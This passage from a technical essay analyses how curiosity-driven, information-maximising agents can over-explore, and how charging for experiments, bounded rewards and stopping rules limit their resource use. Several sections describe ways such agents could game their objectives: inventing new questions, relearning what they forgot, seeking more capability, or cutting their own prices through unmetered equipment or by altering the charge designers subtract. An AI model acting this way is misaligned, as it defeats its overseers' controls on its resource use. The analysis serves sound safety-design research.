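Several later remedies worked only for some kinds of noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes one that predicts only the features of an observation that the agent can affect. It fails once the agent holds the TV's remote control. In another, random network distillation, the agent predicts the output of a fixed network instead of the next observation. This target contains no randomness, but *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) warns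 that if the noise is varied enough, the agent may never learn the target well and may still get stuck.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much random noise reduces exploration by such methods. Their agents drove a simulated car, and the researchers counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent visited. In a second version, one action replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The method based on what the agent can affect visited 91% of the combinations without the noise and 13% with it. A method that rewards disagreement among several models fell from 91% to 61%.

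An agent that explores only to earn reward avoids most of this trouble. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI explores only as far as it expects the knowledge to be useful. Once it is certain enough about its environment, it "naturally stops exploring", whereas an agent with a bonus for novelty or high-entropy observations may not. The approximations of AIXI that Aslanides and colleagues tested effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. An agent that stops exploring can miss better rewards, as happened in one larger maze where the agent settled for a poor dispenser and never found the best one. It may also still seek resources for earning reward.

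### A model class that leaves out the truth

An agent that wrongly assumes a plastic pipe is either copper or lead always expects to learn something from the next test. Its total reward depends on how its designers measure the information it gains. If they reward the net fall in entropy since the start, the total can never exceed 0.693 nats.

If the reward for each update is instead its KL divergence, the agent receives at least 0.879 nats each time its belief moves away from even odds and back. These round trips never end, so its total reward has no limit. The two ways of counting agree on average only if the agent's model correctly describes how the results arise.

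An agent can also become steadily more certain of something false. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, observe that a learner that chooses its own data relies on its model both to choose the data and to interpret them. In one of their experiments, the true relationship is the curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x², but the agent fits a straight line.

Suppose such an agent may test any x from −1 to 1. The most informative tests for fitting a straight line are at the two ends, where the curve has the values −1.5 and 2.5. The line through those points has the value 0.5 at x = 0, but the true value there is 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the agent starts with a vague prior, after 100 tests it will be confident that it knows the value at x = 0 to within about 0.03, but its estimate will be off by about 0.5, almost 17 times that amount.

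The agent still records as much information gain as it would if the relationship were a straight line. As with the Gaussian quantity earlier, the gain does not depend on the readings, so the agent would record the same amount from random numbers. It also has no reason to test the middle of the range, where it would discover its mistake.

In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the agent had to locate the sources of a sound. When the model was wrong, the prediction error of the agent that maximised EIG rose slightly as it collected more data. Their analysis splits the error into parts, one of which is the gap between the truth and the best hypothesis in the model class, and more data cannot reduce that gap.

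*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* reports 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems. In the first, the agent fitted a line and assumed Gaussian noise, but the real noise produced extreme values more often. In the second, it divided subjects between two groups to compare their response rates, which varied more than its model allowed. In both, the agent's stated ranges for the unknown quantities contained the true values much less often than they should have.

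The paper's remedy is to choose designs for the worst case among all models within a set distance of the assumed one. In practice this means raising the probability of the data to a power α between 0 and 1 when updating beliefs, so each reading counts for less. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the agent's estimates.

| Problem | Update | Error with random designs | Error with optimised designs |
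|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a line | Ordinary (α = 1) | 0.682 | 0.257 |
| Fitting a line | Cautious (α = 0.056) | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| Comparing two groups | Ordinary (α = 1) | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| Comparing two groups | Cautious (α = 0.115) | 0.090 | 0.071 |

EIG can still be useful when the model is wrong. Compared with random designs, maximising it cut the error by more than half on the line-fitting problem, but by only 3% on the group comparison.

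Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, found similarly mixed results. Their agent had 30 measurements to find two hidden objects. When some readings were corrupted, maximising EIG could lead it to waste measurements and fail to find both objects. When the agent was only slightly wrong about the distribution of the noise, ordinary EIG still worked well. The cautious method they proposed learned more slowly than the ordinary one in a drug-dosing problem where the model was correct.

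Caution may increase the use of resources. With α = 0.056, a Gaussian measurement adds only 5.6% of its usual precision, so the agent needs about 18 measurements to become as certain as it would normally be after one. An agent that aims for a fixed degree of certainty would run about 18 times as many experiments. That could be the right number if the model is poor, but α is the experimenter's judgement of how far to trust the model.

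### Estimates that favour the designs they overrate

Even an agent with the right model class usually has to estimate EIG by simulation. EIG is the average, over simulated results, of

log(probability of the result given the true hypothesis) − log(overall probability of the result)

The overall probability is an average over hypotheses. The standard method, nested Monte Carlo, estimates it for each simulated result by sampling hypotheses from the prior and averaging their predictions.

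On average, the sampled average is correct but its logarithm is too low. The logarithm curves downwards, so an underestimate of the probability lowers it by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. The EIG estimate subtracts this logarithm, so it is too high. *Optimal experimental design* confirms that the leading error is positive, and *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) adds that it is worst when the inner average uses few samples. Reusing the simulated hypotheses in the inner average, a common shortcut, adds a large error in the opposite direction.

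For the pipe we can calculate the average estimate exactly.

| Hypotheses sampled per result | Estimated EIG of a 90% accurate test (true value 0.368) | Estimated EIG of a 99% accurate test (true value 0.637) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.879 | 2.252 |
| 2 | 0.623 | 1.444 |
| 10 | 0.404 | 0.696 |

All three estimates for the better test are above 0.693 nats, the most that any test could reveal about the pipe. The method also overrates the 99% test more than the 90% test, because the two hypotheses predict more sharply different results for it. An agent that relied on these estimates would therefore give up too much for a better test.

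Choosing the design with the highest estimate adds a further overestimate, even if the individual estimates have no bias, and this error grows as the agent compares more designs. Suppose an agent compares 100 designs that are each worth 0.3 nats, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.55 on average. With 10,000 designs it will be about 0.69.

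*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* tests how much this matters on a line-fitting problem with ten unknowns. The researchers measured regret, which is how far the true value of the chosen design falls short of that of the best one. An agent that simply maximised the estimate had an average regret of 0.327 with 16 simulated results per estimate, and still 0.282 with 256.

A second agent chose designs at random, favouring those with high estimates, but was penalised for departing too far from choosing all designs equally often. In effect, it maximised a lower bound that the true value will very probably exceed. Its regret was 0.077 with 16 results and 0.018 with 256. For ordinary EIG, the agent that simply maximised its estimates lost about 10% of the achievable information, and the second agent lost about 2.5%. The researchers could measure these moderate losses only because the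 problem has an exact solution, so an agent on a harder problem couldn't check how far it was overrating its designs.

### An agent that can renew its own uncertainty

The proof that exploration fades assumes a fixed list of hypotheses. If an agent can add hypotheses as it goes along, its total reward for reducing entropy is

starting entropy + entropy the agent adds − entropy left at the end

Suppose the agent has established that the pipe is copper. It can then ask which of two mills made the pipe, give each even odds, and earn up to another 0.693 nats by finding out. Next it can ask in which month the mill made it. Each answer is true and new to the agent, so this isn't cheating, but the entropy of the original prior no longer limits what the agent can earn.

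An ideal agent that starts with every computable hypothesis has none to add. No computer can store that list, so a practical agent either keeps a model class that may leave out the true hypothesis or invents hypotheses as it needs them. Some researchers want agents that invent them. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes an earlier proposal for an "artificial scientist" that continually invents its own questions and earns rewards for surprising outcomes. This design is attractive for making discoveries, but it removes the limit on how much reward the agent can earn.

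Designers could subtract the added entropy from the reward whenever the agent adds a hypothesis. The question about the mills would then earn nothing overall. But an agent that expected its tests to leave 0.2 nats of doubt would lose 0.2 nats by asking. If the pipe were really plastic, this penalty would discourage the agent from considering plastic and noticing that its model is wrong.

Another option is to fix the question in advance and reward only information about its answer. But the agent may still be able to change the answer. If the question is the order of a pack of cards, the agent can look through the pack, shuffle it and look again. Each shuffle creates about 156 nats of uncertainty, the natural logarithm of the number of possible orders. Designers would have to ask about something the agent can't reset, such as the order of the pack at noon last Monday.

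### Paying for learning progress

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first solution to the noisy TV problem, which was to reward the agent when its prediction errors shrink rather than when they are large. This reduction in error is called learning progress. A random channel is as hard to predict after a thousand hours as at the start, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. The agent also gets no reward for watching a pseudorandom number generator, unless it begins to work out the generator's formula.

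The method of Hou and colleagues uses two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made. The reward is the logarithm of that expected error minus the logarithm of the current version's actual error.

In a test with images of handwritten digits, one starting image always led to the same picture and another led to a random one. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps to reach zero and favoured the random pictures for part of that time. In the simulated car, the learning-progress agent visited 77% of the combinations without noise and 67% with it. Four other methods explored more than this agent without noise, but none did with noise.

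Rewarding learning progress keeps an agent from being drawn to noise, but it still rewards the agent for finding new territory. Hou and colleagues also tried their method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very rare. The agent's curiosity reward faded as it ran out of new things to see, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered an area it had never visited.

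The measure can also exceed what the agent learns. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. This lower bound does not establish their claim that the reward is a monotone indicator of information gain. Designers would need an upper bound to restrain an agent, and there isn't one. If the multiple is one, their formula applied to the pipe gives a reward of 1.10 for a 90% accurate test, which yields 0.368 nats of information. For a test that is wrong once in a million, the reward is 6.9, although there are only 0.693 nats to learn.

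An agent might also inflate the measure by forgetting. The reward depends on the agent's error on what it is observing now, so an agent that forgot one room while studying another might lose no reward at the time. It could then return to the first room and earn reward for the same progress again. Hou and colleagues do not report this behaviour, but neural networks often forget old material when they train on new material.

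Progress also depends on what the agent is able to learn. A larger network or a better sensor would make more patterns learnable, so a learning-progress agent has a reason to want both. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, accepts this openly and writes that curiosity "creates pressure for capability expansion". The paper proposes an agent that earns the following at each step:

learning progress − cost of observing − cost of acting − cost of computing − cost of memory

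Designers set a separate weight for each cost. The agent may change its own sensors, means of action and computing capacity, and Csaky predicts that it will put resources into improving them "until costs dominate". In a limiting case, where the environment is finite and the costs of improvement stay low enough, the agent would continue until almost nothing restricted what it could sense or do. Csaky presents this as a conjecture, not a forecast for real systems.

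The programme is a research plan with no results yet. It lists what would count against its prediction, including an agent that always over-invests, however large the penalty for using resources. Such a penalty stops an agent once it outweighs the value of the agent's measured progress. An agent that can keep its measured progress high by inventing questions or relearning what it has forgotten may never reach that point.

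## Charging for experiments and deciding when to stop

An agent that values only knowledge will repeat a fallible test for as long as the next run promises any information at all. Designers can change this by subtracting a resource penalty, or cost term, from the objective. The agent then maximises

EIG − cost of the experiments

with the cost expressed in nats. Doing nothing scores zero, so an experiment that would teach the agent a billionth of a nat no longer beats it. The agent now has a reason to stop, but when it stops depends on a price that someone has to choose.

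### When another test is worth its price

Suppose the designers charge a fixed amount for each test of the copper-or-lead pipe. An agent that runs a test only if its EIG is higher than the charge will sometimes stop too early. If the charge is 0.16 nats, the first test is worthwhile, because its EIG is 0.368. The second has an EIG of 0.146, so by itself it would lose 0.014 nats. But there is an 18% chance that it will contradict the first and return the agent to even odds, where the agent can expect to earn 0.237 nats, after charges, by testing further. That chance is worth 0.043 nats (18% of 0.237), which more than covers the loss.

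The agent therefore has to count the experiments it might run later. Let V be the most it can expect to earn from now on, after costs. Then

V(beliefs now) = the larger of 0 and [EIG of the next experiment − its cost + expected V(beliefs afterwards)]

The zero is what the agent earns from now on if it stops, and the expression in brackets is what it expects to earn if it continues. It should stop when that expected value is zero or less. For the pipe, this gives the following rules.

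| Price per test (nats) | Best rule | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.368 | Don't test | 0 |
| 0.180 to 0.368 | Test once | 1 |
| 0.043 to 0.180 | Stop when one metal leads by two readings | 2.4 |
| 0.007 to 0.043 | Stop when one metal leads by three readings | 3.7 |

Charging for experiments also limits how many the agent expects to run in total, whereas a pure knowledge seeker that isn't charged has no such limit. The agent can always stop at once and earn zero, so it never follows a plan whose expected total charge exceeds its expected information gain. If its prior has finite entropy H, it can't expect to gain more than H, so at a charge of c per experiment it expects to run at most H/c experiments. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, H is 6.93 nats, so at 0.1 nats per experiment the agent expects to run at most about 69.

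This limit applies to the average number of experiments calculated from the agent's own beliefs. The average in the true environment can be higher by a factor of one over the prior probability of the true hypothesis, as in the proof about the exploring agent Inq. That factor is 1,024 in this example, so the limit rises to about 71,000 experiments.

If the true hypothesis is missing, the proof gives no limit, but charging for tests may still help. With a charge of 0.1 nats per test, the agent that would otherwise test a plastic pipe forever stops after four tests on average, when one metal happens to lead by two readings. The charge limits the testing but doesn't correct the agent's mistake, since it stops 98.8% sure that the pipe is made of that metal.

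Charging for experiments does not correct an inflated measure of information. An agent that counts noise as information would gain 13.8 nats from each look at a screen of random pictures, so subtracting 0.1 nats per look would not stop it from looking for as long as it ran.

### Where the stopping rule comes from

The idea of using the results to decide when to stop an experiment dates from the 1940s, when the statistician Abraham Wald published *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Until then, statisticians usually fixed the sample size in advance. In Wald's test of two hypotheses, the experimenter updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when it reaches an upper or lower limit. Each reading from the pipe multiplies or divides the odds of copper by nine, so stopping when one metal leads by two readings means stopping at odds of 81 to 1. This rule takes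 2.4 tests on average and identifies the right metal 98.8% of the time, compared with 97.2% for a fixed plan of three tests.

Wald's test can be derived by putting a price on observations and on wrong decisions. *The Optimal Level of Experimentation* (Moscarini and Smith, 2001) summarises Wald's 1947 problem, in which someone who must make a decision without knowing the state of the world can first buy independent observations at a constant price. The best policy is to buy them one at a time and act when sufficiently convinced. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) characterises the best policy much more generally, for anyone who can act or keep sampling at each stage and who pays for both observations and wrong actions. It gives explicit solutions for two possible actions and a cost proportional to the number of observations.

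The owner of the old house has the same problem. If the right fitting is worth 100 and each test costs 5, the owner should also stop at a lead of two readings. The owner can subtract the cost of testing from the value of the fitting because both are sums of money. Health economists choose the size of a clinical trial in a similar way, by putting a money value on the health of future patients. An agent with an epistemic objective has no such outside payoff, so its designers have to decide how many nats an hour of laboratory time is worth.

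### Why information per unit of cost is not enough

Designers might hope to avoid that decision by having the agent maximise information divided by cost, which works well for choosing between experiments. Suppose the ordinary pipe test costs 0.1 and has an EIG of 0.368, while a more accurate one costs 0.5 and has an EIG of 0.637. The ordinary test gives 3.7 nats per unit of cost and the accurate one 1.3, so the agent starts with the ordinary test.

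But the ratio is positive for any experiment from which the agent could learn anything. After ten more readings for copper than for lead, the ratio for the ordinary test is still about five billionths of a nat per unit of cost. If that is the best ratio available, an agent that only maximises the ratio runs the test. Doubling every price would not change the agent's behaviour, because all the ratios would halve and their order would stay the same.

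Statisticians who use such ratios add a separate rule for stopping. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2014) describes a procedure for finding which of several hypotheses is true when experiments differ in cost. The experimenter usually picks experiments at random, in the proportions that best separate the leading hypothesis from its closest rival per unit of cost. The experimenter stops when the leading hypothesis explains the data better than every rival by a chosen factor.

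As the acceptable probability of error shrinks towards zero, no other procedure has a lower expected cost, to a close approximation. That cost is roughly

ln(1 / acceptable probability of error) / (best ratio of information to cost)

For the pipe, each tenfold reduction in the acceptable error adds about 1.3 tests, so an agent that required zero error would never finish. The ratio determines how efficiently the agent reaches a given level of certainty, but someone still has to choose that level.

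### Learning what to measure and when to stop

The pipe example has only one experiment to run. Usually an agent must choose what to measure as well as when to stop, and each choice affects the other. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the two choices as a single problem. At each stage, their agent either stops or picks an experiment to run, up to a maximum number of experiments. They prove that, for any fixed way of picking experiments, the agent should stop exactly when the reward for stopping is at least the expected value of continuing.

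They also prove that the agent's total reward is the same on average whether the designers reward it at the end for everything it has learned or after each experiment for what it learned from that experiment. This remains true when the agent decides when to stop. But if the agent's model is wrong, the two totals can differ widely, as with the plastic pipe.

One of their test problems is the Gaussian quantity from earlier, with a prior variance of 9 and a signal strength of up to 3. The table shows the reward, in nats, for stopping after a given number of experiments.

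| Experiments | No price | 0.25 per experiment | 0.5 per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.203 | 1.953 | **1.703** |
| 2 | 2.547 | **2.047** | 1.547 |
| 3 | 2.749 | 1.999 | 1.249 |
| 4 | **2.892** | 1.892 | 0.892 |

Without a charge for experiments, running another is always better, so the agent runs as many as the designers allow. The second experiment adds 0.344 nats of information and the third adds 0.202. With a charge of 0.25 per experiment, the agent stops after two, and with a charge of 0.5, it stops after one. The information gained here doesn't depend on the readings, so the best stopping point doesn't either.

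The differences in the middle column are small. At a charge of 0.25 per experiment, an agent that ran four experiments instead of two would use twice the resources and lose only 0.155 nats. An agent that slightly overestimates how much it will learn could therefore use far more resources than it should.

The agent also chooses the signal strength, between 0.1 and 3, and the charge per experiment doesn't depend on this choice. A stronger signal always gives more information, so the best design is 3 at every stage, whatever the charge. The trained agent settled at about 2.94. If the instrument went up to 30, the agent would use 30, and a single experiment would yield 4.50 nats, the same as 100 experiments at a strength of 3. Raising the charge per experiment would reduce the number of experiments but not their strength, so the designers would have to charge for signal strength to limit it.

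#### Fixed thresholds

Many practical systems stop when a statistic passes a fixed threshold, for example when the remaining uncertainty is low enough. Cheng and Huan use three simulated runs of the Gaussian problem to show how this can go wrong. The agent was set to stop once its accumulated reward, after costs, reached 1.8. In one run, it reached 1.8 after a single experiment and missed larger rewards later. In another, it never reached 1.8, so it continued well past its best point. In the third, it stopped near its best point, but only by luck. The rule is based on the reward earned so far, when the decision to stop should depend on how much more the agent can earn.

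An agent that misses its threshold is the more worrying case for limiting resource use. It keeps experimenting because its results are disappointing, even though further experiments are no longer worth the charge.

#### Stopping too early in training

For most problems, nobody can calculate the value of continuing exactly, so Cheng and Huan train two neural networks, one to choose the next experiment and one to estimate that value. Early in training, the chosen experiments are poor and teach the agent little, so it concludes that continuing is not worthwhile and stops. It then never sees what good experiments at a later stage could achieve, so it has no evidence to correct its estimate.

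The remedy is to ignore the agent's decisions to stop during early training. The probability of obeying them starts near zero, rises gradually, and is above 99.9% for the last 30 rounds. The agent thus experiences long series of experiments before it learns when to stop.

This mattered most in a problem where a moving sensor had to find the source of a pollutant drifting and spreading across a square area. The sensor could take up to four measurements, and where it went first affected where it could go next. With 0.5 nats deducted from the reward for each measurement, ordinary training produced an agent that stopped after 2.4 measurements on average. With the remedy, the average was slightly above three and the reward was substantially higher. In one example, the ordinary agent took two measurements and learned 0.436 nats, for a net loss of 0.564. The agent trained with the remedy started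 from the same place, took three measurements and learned 3.698 nats, for a net gain of 2.198.

The remedy helped less at 0.8 nats per measurement, where the two agents again stopped at different points but earned similar rewards. Training also became unstable or gave worse results when the researchers began obeying the agent's decisions too quickly.

Another version penalized the sensor 3 nats per unit of distance it moved, instead of a fixed amount per measurement. The sensor made shorter moves along a narrower path, but it took more measurements, about 3.6 or 3.7 on average, because they no longer carried a penalty.

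The badly trained agent used fewer resources, which is what someone who wants a modest agent would like to see. But it did so only because it underestimated what it could learn, so this restraint disappears as training improves.

### What happens as experiments get cheaper

With the Gaussian quantity we can calculate exactly how resource use depends on the price. After N experiments at a price of c, the reward is

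½ ln(1 + 81N) − cN

The reward is highest where one more experiment adds as much information as it costs:

81 / (2(1 + 81N)) = c, which gives N = 1/(2c) − 1/81

The number of experiments, N, is therefore about 1/(2c), where c is the charge per experiment, so reducing c to a tenth makes the agent run ten times as many experiments. The total charge, c times N, stays at about half a nat whatever the value of c. Monitoring only the total charge would therefore not reveal even a thousandfold increase in the number of experiments caused by a lower c.

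A bounded reward for information slows this growth. Take the earlier reward of 1 − e^(−I) for total information I, which made no difference to the best plan when experiments carried no price. With a price of c, now in units of that reward, the agent maximises

1 − (1 + 81N)^(−1/2) − cN

because e^(−I) is one over the square root of 1 + 81N. Setting the slope to zero gives

(81/2)(1 + 81N)^(−3/2) = c, so N is about (1/(18c))^(2/3)

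| Price per experiment | Experiments, reward = information | Experiments, bounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 15 |
| 0.00001 | 50,000 | 314 |
| 0.0000001 | 5,000,000 | about 6,760 |

When the price falls by a factor of 100, the agent with the bounded reward runs about 22 times as many experiments instead of 100 times as many. This is a large improvement, but the number of experiments still grows without limit as the price approaches zero.

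The number of experiments grows much more slowly as the charge falls when the agent has only a few hypotheses to choose between. For the pipe, lowering the charge from 0.1 to 0.01 nats per test raises the average number of tests only from 2.4 to 3.7. This is because each reading in favour of one metal divides the remaining doubt by about nine, while the error in a continuous measurement falls only as one over the square root of the number of experiments.

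These figures are for a single question. If the agent can find new quantities to measure, a constant charge per experiment doesn't limit how many it investigates. At 0.25 nats per experiment, each new quantity with the same prior earns the agent 2.047 nats for two experiments, so it has as much reason to investigate the thousandth as the first.

Designers can limit this with a price in two ways. They can apply the bounded reward to the total amount the agent learns. The first measurement of each new quantity yields 2.203 nats, so the reward quickly approaches its maximum. At a price of 0.001 the agent measures four quantities once each and stops, and at 0.00001 it measures six. Alternatively, designers can make the price rise with total use. If the price is 0.01 nats for the first experiment, 0.02 for the second and so on, the agent stops after 220 experiments, because the price of the next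 one would exceed the 2.203 nats it provides.

### Why spending may rise before the agent stops

The cost of research often rises with its speed. A laboratory that wants twice as many results this month may have to hire less able staff, or run experiments that partly duplicate each other. Moscarini and Smith study a decision maker who faces such costs and values a payoff less the later it comes. At each moment, the decision maker chooses whether to stop and, if not, how intensively to experiment.

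Let n be the intensity, c(n) its cost per unit of time, and r the interest rate that measures impatience. Let V be the expected value of the whole project from now on. While the decision maker continues,

rV = nB − c(n)

The left side is what the decision maker loses by waiting. On the right, B is the benefit of one more unit of intensity, which doesn't depend on n. The best intensity is where the marginal cost c′(n) equals B. Putting this into the equation gives

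rV = n c′(n) − c(n)

If the cost is strictly convex, meaning that each further unit of intensity costs more than the one before, the right side increases with n, so a higher V goes with a higher n. For example, if c(n) = n², the equation becomes rV = n². The intensity is then the square root of rV, and the spending at each moment is rV.

Research tends to be most intense just before the decision maker acts, not when the decision maker is most uncertain. Intuitively, delay loses the most when the expected payoff is large, so the decision maker will accept it only if the experiments are very productive. For example, a company deciding whether to build or abandon a new product speeds up its research as success becomes more likely and slows it down after bad news.

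Spending also tends to rise over time. The decision maker expects good and bad news to balance, so its expected future belief equals its present one. But V is a convex function of belief, so changes in belief that balance out still raise V on average as results come in. With quadratic costs, spending rises with V, although it can still fall in a particular run.

Moscarini and Smith prove that spending drifts upward for a wide class of costs, including every cost of the form n^k with k above 1. The intensity also drifts upward under a stricter condition, which these power costs don't meet. The abstract of an earlier version, *Wald Revisited* (1998), informally describes costs that meet this condition as "not very convex". The later paper mentions, as possible evidence, that US clinical trials of new drugs go through three phases of growing size, although regulators prescribe those phases.

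The result is about someone who experiments to make a decision. The equation for n doesn't depend on what the final payoff is for, so it probably also applies to an impatient agent that receives its reward for knowledge when it stops. The best plan for such an agent may include a burst of spending near the end, so its designers shouldn't assume that low spending in the first weeks will continue.

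Convex costs encourage the decision maker to spread experiments out, while impatience encourages running them sooner. With no impatience and no charge for keeping the laboratory open, the decision maker works ever more slowly and returns to Wald's policy of one observation at a time. As the convexity disappears, an impatient decision maker moves towards one very large experiment at the start. A constant price per experiment could therefore make an impatient agent use everything at once. A price that rises with speed spreads the use out, but it doesn't by itself limit the total. Moscarini and Smith also find that when costs are lower and less convex, the decision maker experiments more intensively and demands more certainty before acting.

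### A stopping rule for expensive searches

Engineers face the same stopping problem in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings of a system when each trial uses a lot of resources. For example, an engineer might want the training settings that give an image classifier the fewest errors, where each trial requires training the classifier again. A program keeps a probabilistic model of how good each setting is and uses it to choose what to try next.

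Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, propose stopping the search when no untried setting's expected improvement is worth the cost of testing it. They measure performance by the gap between the best setting found and the best possible one, plus the total cost of the search.

The rule comes from a puzzle about boxes that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. Each box contains an unknown prize and has its own fee for opening it. Weitzman showed how to calculate a fair value for each closed box from its fee and its possible prizes. If the boxes are independent, the best policy is to open them in order of fair value, highest first, and to stop when the best prize so far is at least as good as the fair value of every closed box. In most real searches, one trial also gives information about similar settings, so Xie and colleagues recalculate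 the fair values after each trial, and the policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

A weaker guarantee still holds. If the program chooses its trials by either of two methods that take costs into account, it does at least as well on average as if it had stopped after the first trial. The argument resembles the one for the agent's limit of H/c experiments. Until the program stops, each trial's expected improvement is at least as large as its cost. The improvements can't add up to more than the gap between the first result and the best possible one, so the expected total cost can't exceed that gap plus the cost of the first trial.

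One of the two methods picks the trial with the highest ratio of expected improvement to resources used. The ratio alone doesn't determine when to stop, but the designers express both quantities in the same units, so the program can stop when the best ratio falls to one. For instance, an engineer who would spend 1,000 seconds to raise accuracy by 0.01 values each second at 0.00001 in accuracy.

Designers can also set the charge from a budget. If the first trial uses C of a resource, the largest expected gap is U, and they want to use at most B on average, they can charge U/(B − C) per unit of the resource. With a gap of 50 percentage points and 10,000 seconds left after the first trial, the charge is 0.005 percentage points for each second. This keeps average use within the budget, but a particular search may exceed it unless there is also a hard cap.

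#### Where the rule works and where it loses

Xie and colleagues compared seven stopping rules on 35 tasks that involved tuning a neural network. Their rule was among the best three on 21 to 28 of the tasks, depending on how heavily they penalized time and on which of the two matching methods chose the trials. It stopped before a limit of 200 trials in 584 of 600 searches across six datasets.

On two of three image datasets, however, simple rules, such as stopping after five trials in a row without improvement, did better than this rule at the main price tested. On eight of the 35 tuning tasks, the rule was outside the best three at every price when paired with the fair-value method. On the *adult* dataset, when the program had to estimate the costs as it went, the rule did worse than stopping after the first trials.

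One likely reason is that the program searched for settings with few errors on one set of examples, but the researchers scored it on another set. On the 14 tasks where the rule did relatively poorly at the middle price, only 36% of the 20 best settings on the first set were also among the 20 best on the second, compared with 84% on the other tasks. Xie and colleagues caution that this association doesn't prove the cause.

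The rule failed most clearly when a method that ignores costs chose the trials. With one such method, all 300 searches ran to the limit of 200 trials. A plausible explanation is that the rule keeps the search open as long as some untried setting looks worth its cost, but the method keeps choosing others. The agent then keeps running experiments that aren't worth their cost. A sound stopping rule may therefore fail to stop an agent if another part of the system chooses the experiments by a different standard.

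Even with matching methods, the program's estimates fluctuated, and it sometimes had to ignore a signal to stop. The researchers did not let it stop during a short initial period, and in some tests they averaged the signal over 20 trials. These precautions prevent mistakes, but they also make the search use a minimum amount of resources whatever the price.

### Wrong prices, missing prices and prices the agent can change

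Everything so far assumes that the charge for each experiment matches the resources it uses. In practice, designers often have to base the charge on a substitute measure. Xie and colleagues estimated the running time of a trial from the size of the neural network. When they scored the same searches by actual running time, their rule dropped from first to third place on one dataset.

Larger errors matter more, and setting the price too low is worse than setting it too high. If an agent measuring the Gaussian quantity is charged a tenth of the true cost, it runs ten times as many experiments as it should. The extra experiments gain it 1.15 nats but really cost 4.5, for a net loss of 3.35. If the price is ten times too high, the agent runs a tenth of the right number. It learns 1.15 nats less and saves 0.45, for a net loss of 0.70. Designers who are unsure of the true cost therefore have a reason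 to err on the high side.

A resource without a price causes a different problem, because raising the other prices makes the agent want it more. In the pipe example, suppose that tests have a price but better instruments don't. At 0.1 nats per test, an agent with the 90% accurate test expects to earn 0.383 nats after costs. With a 99% accurate test, it would run one test and earn 0.537, so the better instrument is worth 0.154 nats to it. If the designers raise the price to 0.3, the better instrument is worth 0.269 nats. The higher price makes the agent run fewer tests but want the instrument more. Similarly, charging for experiments but not for computation pushes an agent to compute more.

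The agent may also be able to lower its prices. With the Gaussian quantity and a small price c, the best reward the agent can get is about

½ ln(81/(2c)) − ½

Cutting the price to a tenth therefore adds 1.15 nats, whether the price started at 0.01 or 0.00001. The agent has as much reason to make the fifth such cut as the first, and each cut multiplies the number of experiments it runs by ten.

Some ways to lower a price are harmless in themselves, such as finding a cheaper supplier or inventing a more efficient machine, but their effect depends on what the designers charge the agent for. If they charge for money spent and energy becomes ten times cheaper, the agent uses ten times as much energy. If they charge a fixed amount p for each unit of energy, a more efficient machine lets the agent run more experiments, but the agent's total energy use stays at about 1/(2p). To limit a physical resource,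 it is safer to charge for the resource itself than for the money spent on it.

Designers should also be careful about letting an agent offset its costs with income. If the agent can sell its results and subtract the proceeds from its expenses, its objective becomes information plus profit, which gives it a reason to earn money without limit.

The agent could also lower the price in ways that defeat its purpose, by using unmetered equipment, passing its costs on to someone else, or changing the number that its designers subtract. The incentive to do this depends on how much there is to learn. An agent that studies only the pipe, at 0.1 nats per test, already expects to earn 0.383 of the 0.693 nats available, so removing the price could gain it at most 0.31 nats. An agent that measures a continuous quantity has no such maximum, because its best possible reward grows without limit as the price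 approaches zero.

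## Charging for computation

An agent that is penalized for experiments but not for computation will keep thinking as long as this helps it choose better experiments. Although thinking produces no new data, it can remove much of a limited reasoner's uncertainty, so an agent with an epistemic objective may want computing power as much as instruments.

### Why expected information gain leaves computation out

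Suppose an agent wants to know the trillionth decimal digit of pi. If it gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, its entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. It can reduce that entropy to zero by running a well-known program for long enough, without observing anything outside itself. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) calls the result of such thinking internal information, in contrast to the external information that an experiment provides.

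The EIG formula gives this calculation a value of zero. The formula assumes an ideal Bayesian, whose beliefs obey the rules of probability exactly, and those rules require certainty about everything that follows logically from what the agent already knows. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the ideal Bayesian's entropy about it is zero before and after the calculation. The formula also has no term for the resources used in computing, because an ideal Bayesian sees every consequence at once.

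Designers could instead measure how the agent's actual beliefs change, so that calculation counts as learning. The agent could gain 2.30 nats from every digit of pi it hasn't yet calculated. Later digits take longer to calculate, but there are infinitely many, so the total has no limit. Either way, the agent needs some other reason to stop computing.

### What a computation is worth

The usual way to put a price on thinking comes from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) states their definition, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved:

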